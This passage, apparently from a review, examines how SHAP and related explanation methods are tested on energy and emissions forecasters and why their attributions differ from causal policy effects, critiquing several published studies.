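| Stability | 0.697 | 0.634 | 0.716 | 0.660 |
| Change after deleting the input that raised the prediction most (kWh/m²) | −7.3 | −6.9 | −7.9 | −5.3 |
| Change after deleting the input that lowered it most (kWh/m²) | +6.4 | +5.5 | +5.1 | +6.2 |
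| Overall score | 0.930 | 0.418 | 0.749 | 0.220 |

The comparison between SHAP and LIME is sound because both explain the same trees. SHAP did better on every measure, which is a good reason to prefer it for this model.

The comparison with the other two models is misleading. Haag and colleagues measure faithfulness by how far the prediction moves when they replace the top input with its average. The linear regression's attributions are exact, because the model adds them up to make its prediction. Yet its predictions moved less in the first of the two tests, and it ranked last overall for faithfulness. The score depends on how strongly each model reacts to one input, so it doesn't show whether the explanation is right.

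The other two measures also have problems. For stability, Haag and colleagues group similar homes and check whether the same input is most important in every group, so an explanation scores lower if it correctly shows that a model treats flats and detached houses differently. For consistency, they split the homes into five comparable sets and test whether the spread of each input's attributions differs between them. A fixed linear formula should pass this test easily, so the regression's 14.3% is odd. They may have refitted the regression on each set, in which case the score measures how much the model changes rather than how consistent the explanation is.

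They also tried a neural network, which had an R² of 0.584, but explained only the trees, so the study gives no direct evidence about explanations of deep learning.

There is much less evidence on TimeSHAP and on WindowSHAP, which scores windows of time instead of single steps. *A Comparative Study of Explainable AI Techniques for Short-Term Energy Forecasting* (Omura, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, applied both to three recurrent networks that forecast the net consumption of a Dutch business park. Three people with a background in machine learning looked at 30 charts and rated the methods from 1 to 5. The median fidelity rating was 4 for TimeSHAP and 3 for WindowSHAP.

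People can't tell from a chart whether it matches a network's calculations, so these ratings measure how plausible the explanations looked. One of the three raters gave both methods the lowest rating for stability, and all three found the charts mentally demanding. Omura concludes that TimeSHAP did slightly better, but a one-point difference among three people isn't enough to show which method is better.

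### Using SHAP to choose inputs

Analysts often use SHAP rankings to decide which inputs to keep. They can also test a ranking by removing the low-ranked inputs, retraining the model and measuring its accuracy. The retrained model receives no artificial inputs, but it is a different model from the one that SHAP explained.

In *Harnessing eXplainable artificial intelligence for feature selection in time series energy forecasting*, Van Zyl, Ye and Naidoo (2024) did this for Panama's load, which was also used in the test of attention weights. Their convolutional network, which slides small filters along each series, used a week of hourly values for each of 65 inputs. Removing the lower-ranked half of the inputs made the forecasts more accurate, and they were most accurate with about ten inputs.

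The ranking was less reliable near the top. For Labour Day, 1 May 2019, SHAP correctly gave the upcoming holiday the largest share, but over the whole test year it ranked that input only sixth. Accuracy still fell most when van Zyl and colleagues cut the inputs from seven to five, which removed the holiday input. They suspect that averaging over the year hid its importance, since Panama has only 22 holidays.

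A second study, *Exploring the Effectiveness of SHAP for Feature Selection in National Demand Forecasting* (van Zyl, Ye and Naidoo, 2024), compared SHAP with three other ways of choosing from the same 65 inputs. One kept the inputs that vary most, another used the importance scores of boosted trees, and the third used a genetic algorithm, which trains the network on many combinations of inputs and keeps improving the best ones.

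With 42 or more inputs, SHAP, the boosted trees and the variance method did about equally well. With 20 or fewer, the boosted trees' choices generally beat SHAP's. SHAP's top two inputs were the load and its hour-to-hour change, which carry much of the same information. The genetic algorithm found the best set, nine inputs with an average squared error of 2,364, compared with 2,556 for all 65 inputs. It needed about 41 days of computing, spread over ten machines, while SHAP took 15 minutes.

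SHAP was more useful for trimming a good list of inputs. When van Zyl and colleagues started with 16 inputs chosen by the genetic algorithm and dropped the five with zero SHAP values, the error stayed about the same (2,366 against 2,371).

SHAP may have described the network correctly despite these results. If two inputs carry the same information and the model uses both, a faithful explanation assigns importance to both, but a model retrained with only one may forecast just as well. An attribution ranking can therefore correctly reflect how much the model uses each input and still be a poor guide to how much accuracy would be lost by retraining without it.

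### What a pass establishes

A deletion test does not use the observed load. The analyst compares the forecaster's output on the original inputs with its output on altered inputs, so the score would be the same if every recorded load were wrong. An explanation of the carbon-price network could therefore pass, even though the network did worse than a random walk.

An explanation that passes this test matches the model on average over the forecasts tested, for the kind of replacement input values the analyst used, but the grid may not work the way the model does.

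Retraining tests use the observed load, so they provide some evidence about which inputs help predict future demand. But an input such as yesterday's load can help predict demand without influencing it.

### What a study should disclose

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for any study that reports attributions. The checklist comes from two researchers and is not an agreed standard. The table applies it to a hypothetical load forecaster.

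| Item | What a load-forecasting study might report |
|---|---|
| Model and output | An LSTM trained on 2019–2024; the attributions explain tomorrow's 6 p.m. load in megawatts |
| Inputs and display | Past load grouped by day; the chart shows averages of absolute values |
| Baseline | 500 training hours, spread over seasons and temperatures |
| Rule for missing inputs | Marginal sampling |
| Sampling design | KernelSHAP with 2,000 coalitions |
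| Mathematical guarantees | Attributions add up to the forecast minus the baseline |
| Approximation error and random seeds | Ten runs, with the range of each attribution |
| Sanity check | Attributions change when random weights replace the trained ones |
| Faithfulness and stability | Deletion score against random order; change in attributions after small changes to the inputs |
| Known problems | Temperature and yesterday's load are correlated, so their shares depend on the rule for missing inputs |

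Scrambling the network's weights and recomputing the explanation is a sanity check that takes little computation and is worth doing first. If the explanation looks much the same afterwards, it can't describe what the network learned. An explanation that changes passes the check but can still be wrong.

The faithfulness entry should include the replacement value and the spread of scores across days or series, because the results above depended on both. The checklist covers all kinds of models, so an energy study needs to add its own items. The study should compare the forecaster's accuracy with that of a simple rule, such as repeating last week's load, and state whether any input is part of the formula for the target. The seeds in the checklist concern the sampling of attributions, so the study should also report how much the ranking changes when the network is retrained.

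## Why an attribution is not the effect of a policy

An explanation that passes every test so far describes the forecaster correctly. But a government considering a carbon tax needs to know the causal effect of the price, meaning how much emissions would change if the government deliberately changed the price. The attribution can be a poor guide to that effect even when the forecasts are accurate.

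### Confounding, reverse causation and mediation

A confounder is a variable that influences both the input and the outcome. *Understanding the European energy crisis through structural causal models* (Schreyer, Tausendfreund and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from France. In hourly data from April 2018 to April 2020, electricity prices were higher when more nuclear capacity was available. The confounder is expected demand. Plant operators schedule maintenance for the summer, when demand and prices are low, so nuclear availability and prices are both high in winter. When Schreyer and colleagues divided the hours into four groups with similar load, more nuclear capacity went with lower prices in every group. A price forecaster without load or the season among its inputs would learn the wrong sign for the effect of nuclear capacity, and a faithful attribution would reproduce it.

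In reverse causation, the outcome influences the input. Carbon prices, for example, rise when emissions are high. In an invented trading system, firms can save unused allowances for later, so yearly emissions vary. In a normal year, firms emit 100 Mt and an allowance costs €60. Each extra euro on the price makes firms cut 0.2 Mt, and each extra Mt raises the price by €2 because firms compete for allowances. In a boom, firms would emit 114 Mt at the normal price, but the price rises to €80 and they cut back to 110 Mt. In an equally large slump, the price falls to €40 and emissions fall to 90 Mt.

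A forecaster trained on these years with price as its only input predicts 0.5 Mt more emissions for each extra euro. For the boom year, SHAP attributes +10 Mt to the high price, which correctly describes this forecaster. But if the government set the price at €80 in a normal year, emissions would fall to 96 Mt. An adviser who mistook the attribution for the effect of the price would recommend a lower carbon price to cut emissions.

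Mediation means that one input affects the outcome through another. Economic growth raises energy use, and producing the energy emits CO2. Suppose a country's GDP is $100 billion above its average, which adds 500 PJ to its energy use. Its total energy use is 600 PJ above average, and each PJ emits 0.06 Mt of CO2, so emissions are 36 Mt above average. A model that receives both inputs can predict emissions without using GDP, because emissions can be calculated almost exactly from the energy burned. SHAP with marginal sampling then attributes +36 Mt to energy use and zero to GDP, although the extra GDP caused 30 of the 36 Mt.

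### The warning in SHAP's own documentation

The SHAP package's documentation includes an article on this problem, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg (who developed SHAP) and colleagues. They simulated 10,000 customers deciding whether to renew a subscription, so they knew the true effect of every factor. They then trained boosted trees on eight inputs and compared the SHAP values with the true effects.

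| Input | SHAP plot | True effect on renewals | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More renewals | None from reporting; meeting a bug lowers renewals | Customers who need the product use it more and report more bugs |
| Discount | Fewer renewals | Small increase | Sales staff give discounts to customers who seem likely to leave |
| Advertising | More renewals | None | Spending follows usage and recent upgrades |
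| Sales calls | Small increase | Larger increase | The model credits the customer contacts that calls lead to |
| Regional economy | More renewals | About the same | No difference |

The model helps a finance department estimate revenue, since customers who report more bugs really are more likely to renew. It would badly mislead an engineering team that wanted to know what to change because, as Dillon and colleagues write, "making correlations transparent does not make them causal."

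SHAP estimated the economy's effect correctly because the economy was unrelated to the model's other inputs and to any factors the model left out. Among energy inputs, weather comes closest to meeting this condition, since electricity use doesn't change the next day's temperature. Even so, a load-forecasting model's attribution to temperature may include the effects of daylight or school holidays, which follow the same seasons. Carbon prices, GDP and the fuel mix are much further from meeting the condition.

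Many researchers ignore such warnings. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. They also tested both methods on data simulated from a simple linear formula. The explanations often got the sign of an input's true marginal effect wrong, even when the inputs were independent and the model was accurate.

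One reason is that an attribution is measured against a baseline. In the earlier table of an invented country's fuels, coal had a value of −19.0 Mt because the country burned 200 PJ less than usual, although burning coal raises emissions. Dividing −19.0 by −200 gives 0.095 Mt per PJ, which is coal's emission factor. Ragodos and colleagues recommend this division, which improved the results in their tests but did not remove the problem. They would use explanations only to propose hypotheses that researchers then test by other means.

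### Average and marginal emissions

People who save electricity or shift its use to another hour often want to know how much CO2 this avoids. The average emission factor is the grid's carbon intensity. The marginal emission factor is the change in emissions when demand changes by one unit, and it depends on which plants respond.

Suppose in one hour a grid gets 5 GWh from wind and nuclear plants, which emit nothing while running, and 15 GWh from gas plants that emit 400 g/kWh. Emissions are 6,000 tonnes for 20 GWh, an average of 300 g/kWh. If a factory uses 1 MWh less, the wind and nuclear plants keep running and a gas plant generates 1 MWh less. This saves 400 kg of CO2, whereas multiplying 1 MWh by the average gives 300 kg.

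The error can be much larger when someone shifts demand between hours:

| | 6 p.m. | 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and nuclear (GWh) | 5 | 7 |
| Gas at 400 g/kWh (GWh) | 15 | 0 |
| Coal at 900 g/kWh (GWh) | 0 | 2 |
| Average factor (g/kWh) | 300 | 200 |
| Plant that responds to demand | Gas | Coal |
| Marginal factor (g/kWh) | 400 | 900 |

A building manager who moves 1 MWh of electricity use from 6 p.m. to 3 a.m. raises emissions by 500 kg, because a coal plant supplies the extra power at night. Calculated from average carbon intensity, the same move would appear to cut emissions by 100 kg. The carbon-intensity forecasters for Australian states described earlier predict this average, so even a perfect forecast could lead a user to choose the wrong hour.

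The plant that responds to a change in demand can be very different from the typical plant, as in France. Gas supplies a small share of French electricity, yet Schreyer and colleagues found that the gas price had the largest influence on French power prices. In many markets, gas plants start last because they are the most expensive to run, and the last plant to start sets the price for everyone. That plant is usually also the one that reduces its output when demand falls.

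A forecaster's attribution to demand contains some information about the marginal factor. Suppose a forecaster predicts total emissions on the 6 p.m. grid, and the baseline is an hour with the same wind and nuclear output but 2 GWh less demand, at 18 GWh. If the forecaster attributes +800 tonnes to the extra 2 GWh, dividing the tonnes by the GWh gives 400 g/kWh, the correct marginal factor.

If the forecaster predicts average intensity instead, the attribution is harder to use. Intensity is 289 g/kWh at 18 GWh and 300 at 20, so demand gets +11 g/kWh. An analyst can still recover the marginal factor $m$ from the intensity $I$ and demand $D$:

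$$m = I + D\,\frac{dI}{dD}$$

At 20 GWh, each additional GWh raises intensity by 5 g/kWh, so $m$ is 300 + 20 × 5 = 400.

Both calculations need a model that has learned the effect of demand alone. On a real grid, demand often peaks in the evening as solar output falls. Suppose each extra GWh of demand usually comes with 0.5 GWh less solar power, and the forecaster has no input for solar output or the time of day. Gas plants then supply 1.5 GWh more for each extra GWh of demand, and the model learns a factor of 600 g/kWh, more than any gas plant on this grid emits. The attribution also can't show which plants respond, or how a lasting fall in demand would change which plants companies build or close. It shows how strongly the forecast depends on demand, and an analyst should check that number against the recorded output of individual plants before using it to estimate savings.

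### Double machine learning

Statisticians have methods for estimating effects from past data, and one of them, double machine learning, uses the same kinds of model as forecasters do. The analyst first chooses the input of interest, called the treatment, and the possible confounders. One model predicts the treatment from the confounders, and another predicts the outcome from them. The effect is the slope between what the two models failed to predict:

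$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i (d_i - \hat d_i)(y_i - \hat y_i)}{\sum_i (d_i - \hat d_i)^2}$$

Here $d_i$ is the treatment in case $i$, $y_i$ is the outcome, and hats mark predictions. For the French grid, an analyst could predict both nuclear availability and the price from load, then check whether the price was lower than predicted in hours when more nuclear capacity was available than predicted.

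In the subscription example, the method correctly found no evidence that advertising affected renewals (a p-value of 0.85), because the data included everything that influenced advertising. For discounts, it estimated a large negative effect when the true one is slightly positive, because the data didn't measure how much customers needed the product.

The analyst must also leave out of the controls anything the treatment affects. If energy use is a control in a study of GDP's effect, the method measures only the part of the effect that doesn't pass through energy use, which may be almost nothing. Dillon and colleagues advise including a variable when its role is unclear, since leaving out a confounder can make an effect appear where there is none.

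*Uncovering CO2 Drivers with Machine Learning in High- and Upper-Middle-Income Countries* (Magazzino, Monarca and colleagues, 2025) applied double machine learning to data on 80 countries from 2011 to 2020. The outcome was CO2 emissions per person, and the treatments were GDP per person and the share of fossil fuels in energy use. The controls were methane emissions, the renewable share of electricity, trade and food production. A rise of one standard deviation in the fossil share was associated with a rise of 0.235 standard deviations in emissions per person, and an equivalent rise in GDP per person was associated with a rise of 0.451. A fossil share 10 percentage points lower therefore goes with about 0.71 tonnes less CO2 per person.

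Arithmetic alone gives nearly the same figure. The average country in the data gets 78.7% of its energy from fossil fuels and emits 6.95 tonnes per person. If it cut the fossil share by 10 points while keeping its total energy use and its mix of coal, oil and gas the same, it would burn 12.7% less fossil fuel and emit about 0.88 tonnes less per person. The fossil share is one factor in the product that determines emissions, along with total energy use and the fuel mix. The method has therefore recovered about four fifths of an accounting relationship that could be known without a causal study.

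Controlling for methane may also hide some of the effect of fossil fuel use, because some methane leaks from coal mines and gas pipelines. The standard errors are probably too small, since 800 country-years from 80 slowly changing countries contain much less information than 800 independent observations. Magazzino and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured shocks could affect both GDP and emissions, and they suggest that future work look for outside events that change income or the fuel mix. They still call economic scale and the fuel mix "the primary levers" for near-term emissions, but a government can't set either directly. It can subsidise wind farms or tax coal, but the study doesn't estimate the effects of those policies.

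A more useful treatment would be a policy that some places adopted and others didn't. Suppose power-sector emissions fall from 100 to 85 Mt in a region that introduces a carbon price, and from 100 to 95 Mt in a similar region without one. If emissions in the first region would also have fallen by 5 Mt without the price, then the price reduced them by 10 Mt. This method, called difference-in-differences, depends on that assumption.

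*Applying causal machine learning to assess and improve cleantech policy design*, an article in *Nature Energy*, discusses how causal machine learning could compare policy scenarios and show where, how and for whom policies such as subsidies and carbon prices work. For example, a heat-pump subsidy might raise adoption by 6 percentage points among the fifth of homes without a gas connection and by 1 point among the rest. The average effect of 2 points would hide this difference. These methods suit policy questions much better than SHAP does, because they include the policy as a variable. But they don't remove confounding. If enthusiastic regions adopt subsidies first, a flexible model's estimate of the subsidy's effect can include the effect of that enthusiasm.

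### Shapley values with a causal graph

Other researchers have tried to build causal knowledge into SHAP. They start from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) defines the forecast for a coalition $S$ as

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

The $do$ means that an analyst sets the inputs in $S$ to their values, and the inputs that depend on them respond as the graph specifies. Setting GDP changes energy use, but setting energy use leaves GDP as it was. Conditional sampling would change GDP even when the analyst sets energy use, because it uses only the correlation.

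Bucur, in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, works out the results for models with two related inputs. Applied to the country whose emissions were 36 Mt above average, the formulas give:

| Method | GDP (Mt) | Energy use (Mt) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0 | +36 |
| Causal, GDP drives energy use, averaged over all orders | +15 | +21 |
| Causal, GDP drives energy use, causes added first | +30 | +6 |
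| Causal, energy use drives GDP | 0 | +36 |

The third row matches the true effect of the extra GDP in the example. All four rows use the same data, so to get the third, the analyst has to know that GDP drives energy use and decide to add causes before their consequences.

*Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates the graph from the data using the PC algorithm, which removes the arrow between two variables if they are unrelated once others are known. Here it would correctly find no direct arrow from GDP to emissions, since GDP adds nothing once energy use is known. But the same would be true if energy use drove GDP, so the algorithm could not determine the direction of the arrow between GDP and energy use. An economist would still have to choose between +30 and 0 for GDP.

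*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) proposes a newer variant that gives credit to each arrow in the graph, then adds up the credit for the arrows leaving each input. This shows which route an effect takes, but the method again needs a known graph.

A correct graph doesn't solve the whole problem either. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025), a review, gives the example of a tax cut that raises spending by raising people's income. Ordinary SHAP might credit income, while causal Shapley values would credit the tax cut. The review says causal Shapley values ensure that credit reflects causal influence, and it calls the distinction vital for simulating fiscal policy. This claim is too strong, because causal Shapley values change how the other inputs respond but still use the trained model $f$ to turn inputs into a forecast.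 In the invented trading system, the model has learned that each euro adds 0.5 Mt. If an analyst sets the price to €80, the model still forecasts 110 Mt, and the causal Shapley value of the price is still +10.

Schreyer and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by modelling the whole causal graph. They drew it from their knowledge of electricity markets and used data from 2018 to 2023 to fit a linear equation for each variable in terms of its direct causes. The equation for French prices had an R² of 0.92. They then multiplied each coefficient by the change in its variable after October 2021, when the European energy crisis was beginning. They estimated that the higher gas price added more than €110 per MWh to French prices and more than €65 to Spanish ones, and that the loss of nuclear capacity cut France's net exports by 5.6 gigawatts.

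They also fitted boosted trees to the same graph and explained them with Shapley Flow, another method that assigns credit to arrows. For French prices, the gas price again had the strongest direct effect, followed by load and nuclear availability. Unlike ordinary SHAP values, these are estimates of effects. They are only as good as the graph, but other analysts can at least see each arrow and dispute it.

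### An emulator can be checked by experiment

Emulators of integrated assessment models offer a rare chance to check an attribution against an experiment, because researchers can rerun the simulation with a different gas price, which they cannot do with a real economy such as France's.

Shin and colleagues trained their emulators, called ML-IAM, on 1,120 of the 3,131 scenarios in the database for the IPCC's 2022 assessment. Most of the others lacked the power plant costs, efficiencies and lifetimes that make up 37 of the 42 inputs. Each scenario covers 21 regions on average, which gives 23,462 series of projected values, one for each region in each scenario.

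In the November 2026 version, the average R² on held-out series was 0.971 for the LSTM and 0.985 for the Temporal Fusion Transformer. A linear regression scored 0.710, so the networks had learned something well beyond a simple trend. To explain the networks, Shin and colleagues used expected gradients, with 500 input windows and a background of 200 others. For the boosted trees they used Tree SHAP. Apart from past values of the output itself, the leading inputs were:

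| Output | Leading input |
|---|---|
| CO2, coal, oil | Carbon price in all three models |
| Solar, wind | GDP or population |
| Gas, nuclear, methane, nitrous oxide | Carbon price, GDP or population, depending on the model |

Three quite different models give the same main driver for CO2, and in the neural networks high carbon prices lower the predicted emissions. This is good evidence that high prices and low emissions go together in the scenarios. For four of the nine outputs, however, a different model with nearly the same accuracy gives a different main driver.

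Shin and colleagues class the carbon price as an input that modellers set in advance, but in many of these simulations the modeller sets a limit on total emissions and the simulation calculates the price needed to stay within it. Suppose two scenarios have the same limit, but one rules out carbon capture and needs a price of $400 per tonne, while the other needs only $200. Emissions are about the same in both, so an emulator whose inputs don't indicate the ban would learn from this pair that doubling the price has almost no effect on emissions. Its attributions might then understate the effect of a higher price within any one simulation.

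When a scenario doesn't report an input, the neural networks receive a typical value and a flag that marks the input as missing. These flags aren't economic quantities, but they rank among the most important inputs for the LSTM and, to a lesser extent, the transformer. Which inputs a scenario reports depends mainly on which simulation produced it, so the flags help the network identify the simulation. An emulator can legitimately use this information, but as Shin and colleagues point out, a high rank for a cost's flag doesn't mean that the cost matters.

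Shin and colleagues also warn that the networks' SHAP values can vary with the background sample, and that readers should treat the patterns as "suggestive". In January 2026, a referee had called the SHAP analysis in an earlier version "somewhat over-interpreted" and recommended a sensitivity analysis. The published plots show each input's share of the total attribution, so they can't be used to work out how many tonnes of emissions a $10 rise in the carbon price would save.

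A simple, direct check would be to raise the carbon price in one scenario by 10%, keep everything else the same and rerun the original simulation. The change in emissions is the causal effect of the price within that simulation, and an analyst could compare it with the attribution and with the emulator's change for the same inputs. MESSAGEix is a good candidate because its code is public and the transformer reproduces it with an R² of 0.991. Each run takes three minutes to four hours, so 20 reruns would take at most 80 hours. GCAM is also open but would be a poor choice, because its scenarios report few of the required inputs and the three emulators reproduce it with an R² of only 0.75 to 0.81.

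Shin and colleagues report no such rerun of the original simulation. They tested accuracy on scenarios already in the database, where the carbon price usually changes together with many other assumptions. Their website lets users change the carbon price, technology costs, population or GDP and see how the emulator responds, but the experiment also requires rerunning the original simulation with the same changes. No published study appears to compare any IAM emulator's attributions with such reruns.

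Attributions should come closest to policy effects in a GCAM emulator by Holmes and colleagues, which Shin and colleagues describe. Its training scenarios came from a designed experiment in which researchers deliberately varied 12 energy inputs, and inputs that researchers vary independently have no confounders. The attributions would still be effects in GCAM, which may respond to a carbon price differently from a real economy.

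### Cement kilns, where operators set the inputs

In a factory, the people who read the explanation can often change the inputs themselves. In *A Multi-Plant Machine Learning Framework for Emission Prediction, Forecasting, and Control*, Fayaz, Montiel-Bohorquez and colleagues (2026) studied cement plants and built a controller for one of them, a North American plant that records its operation every minute. Their model predicts nitrogen oxides (NOx), air pollutants that form in the hot kiln, from seven settings that operators can adjust: two air flows, a fan speed, two fuel rates, the kiln's drive power and the pressure at its inlet. The model's average error was 7.4%.

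Fayaz and colleagues used SHAP to check whether the model had learned sensible relationships. In both the SHAP values and the plain correlations, more fuel in the calciner (the chamber that preheats and decomposes the raw material) and a faster fan went with more NOx. They take this agreement as support for the model, but both results come from the same records, so any confounding would affect both. For instance, the model's inputs don't include the composition of the raw material. A batch that is hard to burn may need more fuel and a hotter flame, and the model would attribute the whole rise in NOx to the fuel. Fayaz and colleagues describe the SHAP values as statistical attributions that depend on past operating patterns, not as direct causal relationships.

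A search algorithm then looked for settings with lower predicted NOx. It could change each setting by at most 5% and could not increase total fuel. Over 3,761 trials that started from ordinary past conditions, average NOx was predicted to fall from 324 to 210 parts per million (ppm), or by 34%. In 19 trials that started above 500 ppm, the predicted fall was 64%.

To test whether the predictions were realistic, Fayaz and colleagues compared each recommended state with the most similar one in the plant's history and found a similarity of 98%. This shows that the recommended settings were normal for the plant, but it is weak evidence about NOx because the score is an average over all the variables. If NOx is one of eight, it could differ by up to 16% of its historical range and the score would still be 98%. Recorded NOx ranged from about 90 to 1,000 ppm, so the difference could be roughly 146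 ppm, which is more than the average reduction. If the score was calculated with the printed formula, which includes only the seven settings, it contains no information about NOx.

Another result suggests that part of the reduction may not be real. In 158 trials that started below 250 ppm, average NOx rose from 225 to 256 ppm. The algorithm searches for low NOx, so it could have kept the original settings unless its penalties for unusual combinations ruled them out. Fayaz and colleagues may therefore have compared measured NOx at the start with predicted NOx at the end. Very high readings are partly due to factors missing from the model's inputs, so its prediction would be lower than the measurement even if the settings didn't change. That could account for some of the 64%.

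The controller has not yet run in a working plant, and nobody has tested the attributions by changing the settings. Operators could do this with a small randomised trial, moving one setting up or down by 2% on a coin toss and holding it for about an hour each time, since NOx depends on roughly the previous 20 minutes. The average difference in measured NOx between the two positions would estimate the causal effect of that setting, which they could compare with the change the model predicts.

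## Explanations in policy advice and in law

Researchers who explain an emissions model often end with recommendations to governments. These usually sound reasonable, so readers have little reason to check whether they came from the model, its explanation or what the researchers already believed. One study published in March 2026 gives enough detail to trace each recommendation to its source.

### From 107 countries to a climate strategy

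In *Deep Learning and XAI for Carbon Dioxide Emissions Prediction*, Ma, Li and Kovshov trained a neural network on a public dataset of 107 countries from 2000 to 2020. The network estimates a country's CO2 emissions from five years of data on 14 inputs, including electricity from fossil fuels, electricity from renewables, land area, latitude, population density and GDP per person. Its R² on the test set was 0.9951.

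Ma and colleagues conclude from this score that their policy scenarios are "numerically meaningful and robust". But they also report a very large average percentage error, which they put down to countries with low emissions. Both results are possible because R² depends mostly on the biggest emitters. An overestimate of 20 Mt hardly matters for China, which emits more than 10,000 Mt a year, but it would triple the estimate for a country that emits 10 Mt. The score is therefore a poor measure of how well the network works for most of the 107 countries.

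Electricity from fossil fuels had the largest average SHAP contribution, about 109,000 (the unit is probably thousands of tonnes), followed by land area with 49,000 and electricity from renewables with 40,000. Fossil electricity unsurprisingly came first, since the target includes power plants' emissions. Land area probably ranks high because it indicates a country's size. Total population is not an input, so the network can only derive it from land area and population density.

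Higher values of all three inputs, including electricity from renewables, raised the predicted emissions. Large economies generate more electricity of every kind, which is enough to explain the pattern. Ma and colleagues report a similar result for the renewable share of energy, which raised the prediction in their example of a single country. They say readers should take it as an association, "not as direct causal evidence about renewable policies". Their conclusion nevertheless lists among the findings of the SHAP analysis that "a higher proportion of renewable energy helps reduce emissions". That is very likely true, but the SHAP values for renewable electricity show the opposite association.

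For the scenarios, they raised and lowered three inputs by 50%, one at a time, and recorded the network's estimates for 2006 to 2020. The table lists the results separately from their interpretation.

| Input changed | What the network did | What Ma and colleagues added |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity from fossil fuels | Halving it lowered predicted emissions a lot | Cutting the fossil share has a direct effect on emissions and should come first |
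| Renewable capacity per person | Halving it raised predicted emissions | Fossil plants would have to fill the gap, so countries should expand renewables |
| Land area | Halving it lowered predicted emissions slightly | Land restoration policies matter in the long term |

The scenario for renewable capacity can't support the researchers' explanation that fossil plants filled the gap, because they held every other input at its historical value, including electricity from fossil fuels. The network had learned that countries with more renewable capacity per person tend to have lower emissions. The explanation about fossil plants came from the researchers' knowledge of power systems.

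The fossil scenario has a related problem. Suppose a country generates 100 TWh from fossil fuels and 50 TWh from low-carbon sources, so the low-carbon share is a third. If fossil generation falls to 50 TWh, the share rises to a half. But the low-carbon share is a separate input that the scenario leaves at a third, so the network has to estimate emissions from an impossible combination of inputs.

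The recommendation on land has the weakest basis. No government can halve a country's land area, and the model has no input for forests, farming or soil. Ma and colleagues base their recommendation of ecological restoration on the size of a country, treating "land area" as if it meant land management.

They acknowledge some of these limits, describing the scenarios as "local sensitivity experiments" and the 50% changes as stylised stress tests, not policy targets. But they omit these reservations from their final advice, which is to use less fossil fuel now, then add renewables and improve grids, then restore land. The first two parts are sound, for reasons that energy analysts knew long before anyone trained this network.

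The choice of inputs for the scenarios also affected the message. Electricity from renewables ranked third by SHAP value but has no scenario, whereas renewable capacity per person, which ranked twelfth, has one. Judging by its SHAP values, a 50% increase in electricity from renewables would probably have raised the predicted emissions, and Ma and colleagues would have had to explain why more renewable power appeared to be bad for the climate. Nothing suggests that they chose the inputs to avoid this result, but readers of the scenarios alone would not know about it.

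### Three studies of China

Studies of Chinese emissions go from model to advice in a similar way. Among them, *Explainable Machine Learning for Urban Carbon Dynamics* (2026) is the most careful about SHAP and draws the most detailed conclusions from it. It uses boosted trees, not deep learning, to model Shanghai's emissions from 24 yearly observations and 77 inputs. The test was fair, because each year's forecast came from a model trained only on earlier years. The best of four models had an R² of 0.66 and the others scored 0.29, −3 and −6.31, so the result depends heavily on the choice of model.

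The paper warns that SHAP values are not causal effects and can't separate the influence of inputs that rise together. It then uses the SHAP plots to identify thresholds at which an input's influence on emissions changes: 157,000 physicians, 1,678 schools, an urbanisation rate of 88.2%, and a secondary-industry share of 29.8%. Many of these quantities rose or fell fairly steadily over the period, so a threshold may only reflect when the quantity reached that value. Emissions levelled off after 2017, and any series that was rising at the time will appear to have a turning point near its 2017 value.

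The paper recommends a population of about 25 million by 2035, which matches the limit in the city's existing master plan. It also recommends research spending of 5.5% of the city's GDP, although research spending isn't among the 11 inputs of the model used for the scenarios. The paper often describes its thresholds as consistent with official plans, but this agreement is weak support for either the thresholds or the plans, because the researchers knew the plans when they interpreted the plots.

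*Decoding China's Transport Decarbonization Pathways* (2025) covers transport emissions in 30 provinces from 1990 to 2019. The title calls the neural network interpretable, but the explanation comes from an earlier step that used a lasso to reduce 18 candidate inputs to six. One of the six is transport's gasoline consumption, which is also a term in the formula used to calculate the emissions. The network's R² was 0.9989, but the data had been shuffled, so the test set could contain years next to those in the training set.

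The forecasts to 2050 depend on growth rates that the researchers chose for each input. In the baseline scenario, service-sector GDP grows by 6% a year and gasoline use by 2% from 2020 to 2025. In the low-carbon scenario, GDP grows by 4% and gasoline use falls by 1%. Emissions peak at 1,197 Mt in 2035 in the baseline and at 1,045 Mt in 2030 or 2031 in the low-carbon scenario (the paper gives both years). Part of the difference therefore comes from assuming slower growth in service-sector GDP. The paper recommends clean energy and a better transport structure, but the model has no input for electric vehicles or for the share of freight that goes by rail.

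In the third study, the advice contradicts the attribution. Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Carbon Emission Prediction in China Considering New Quality Productive Forces*, modelled the emissions of 275 Chinese cities. "New quality productive forces" is a Chinese government term for growth led by advanced technology, which they measured with an index built from items such as robot density and broadband subscriptions. In the SHAP results, a higher index slightly raised predicted emissions. Xie and Zhang report this and suggest that the benefits have yet to arrive, but they still write in the abstract that advancing these forces, along with the digital economy and AI, "can significantly contribute to reducing urban carbon emissions".

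Their R² of 0.991 is also less impressive than it looks, because they split 41,449 monthly observations at random into training and test sets. Each city has about 12 rows per year, and most of the inputs come from yearbooks, so those inputs probably change little from month to month. A typical test row would then have about eight near-copies in the training set.

### Who relies on these explanations

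There is no well-documented case of a government, grid operator or international body basing an energy or emissions decision on SHAP values or attention weights. Contributors to the IPCC's reports use decompositions of emissions, but these break down a known formula rather than a trained network. The transport study has the closest link to a government, because one of the two institutions behind it is a centre of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. The paper does not report that the agency used the results. Ma and colleagues had no outside support and name no government that has adopted their advice.

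Some policymakers and control-room staff may rely on these explanations even though no cases are documented. Governments often don't publish the analysis behind a decision, and control rooms have no reason to announce which charts their staff look at. But until such cases are documented, the claim that explainable AI "supports policymakers" in this field is only a hope.

Causal machine learning suits policy questions better, but documented uses of it by governments are almost as rare. In one case, the Australian Capital Territory's education directorate worked with researchers to estimate how students' wellbeing in high school affects their later results.

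### Whether explanations improve decisions

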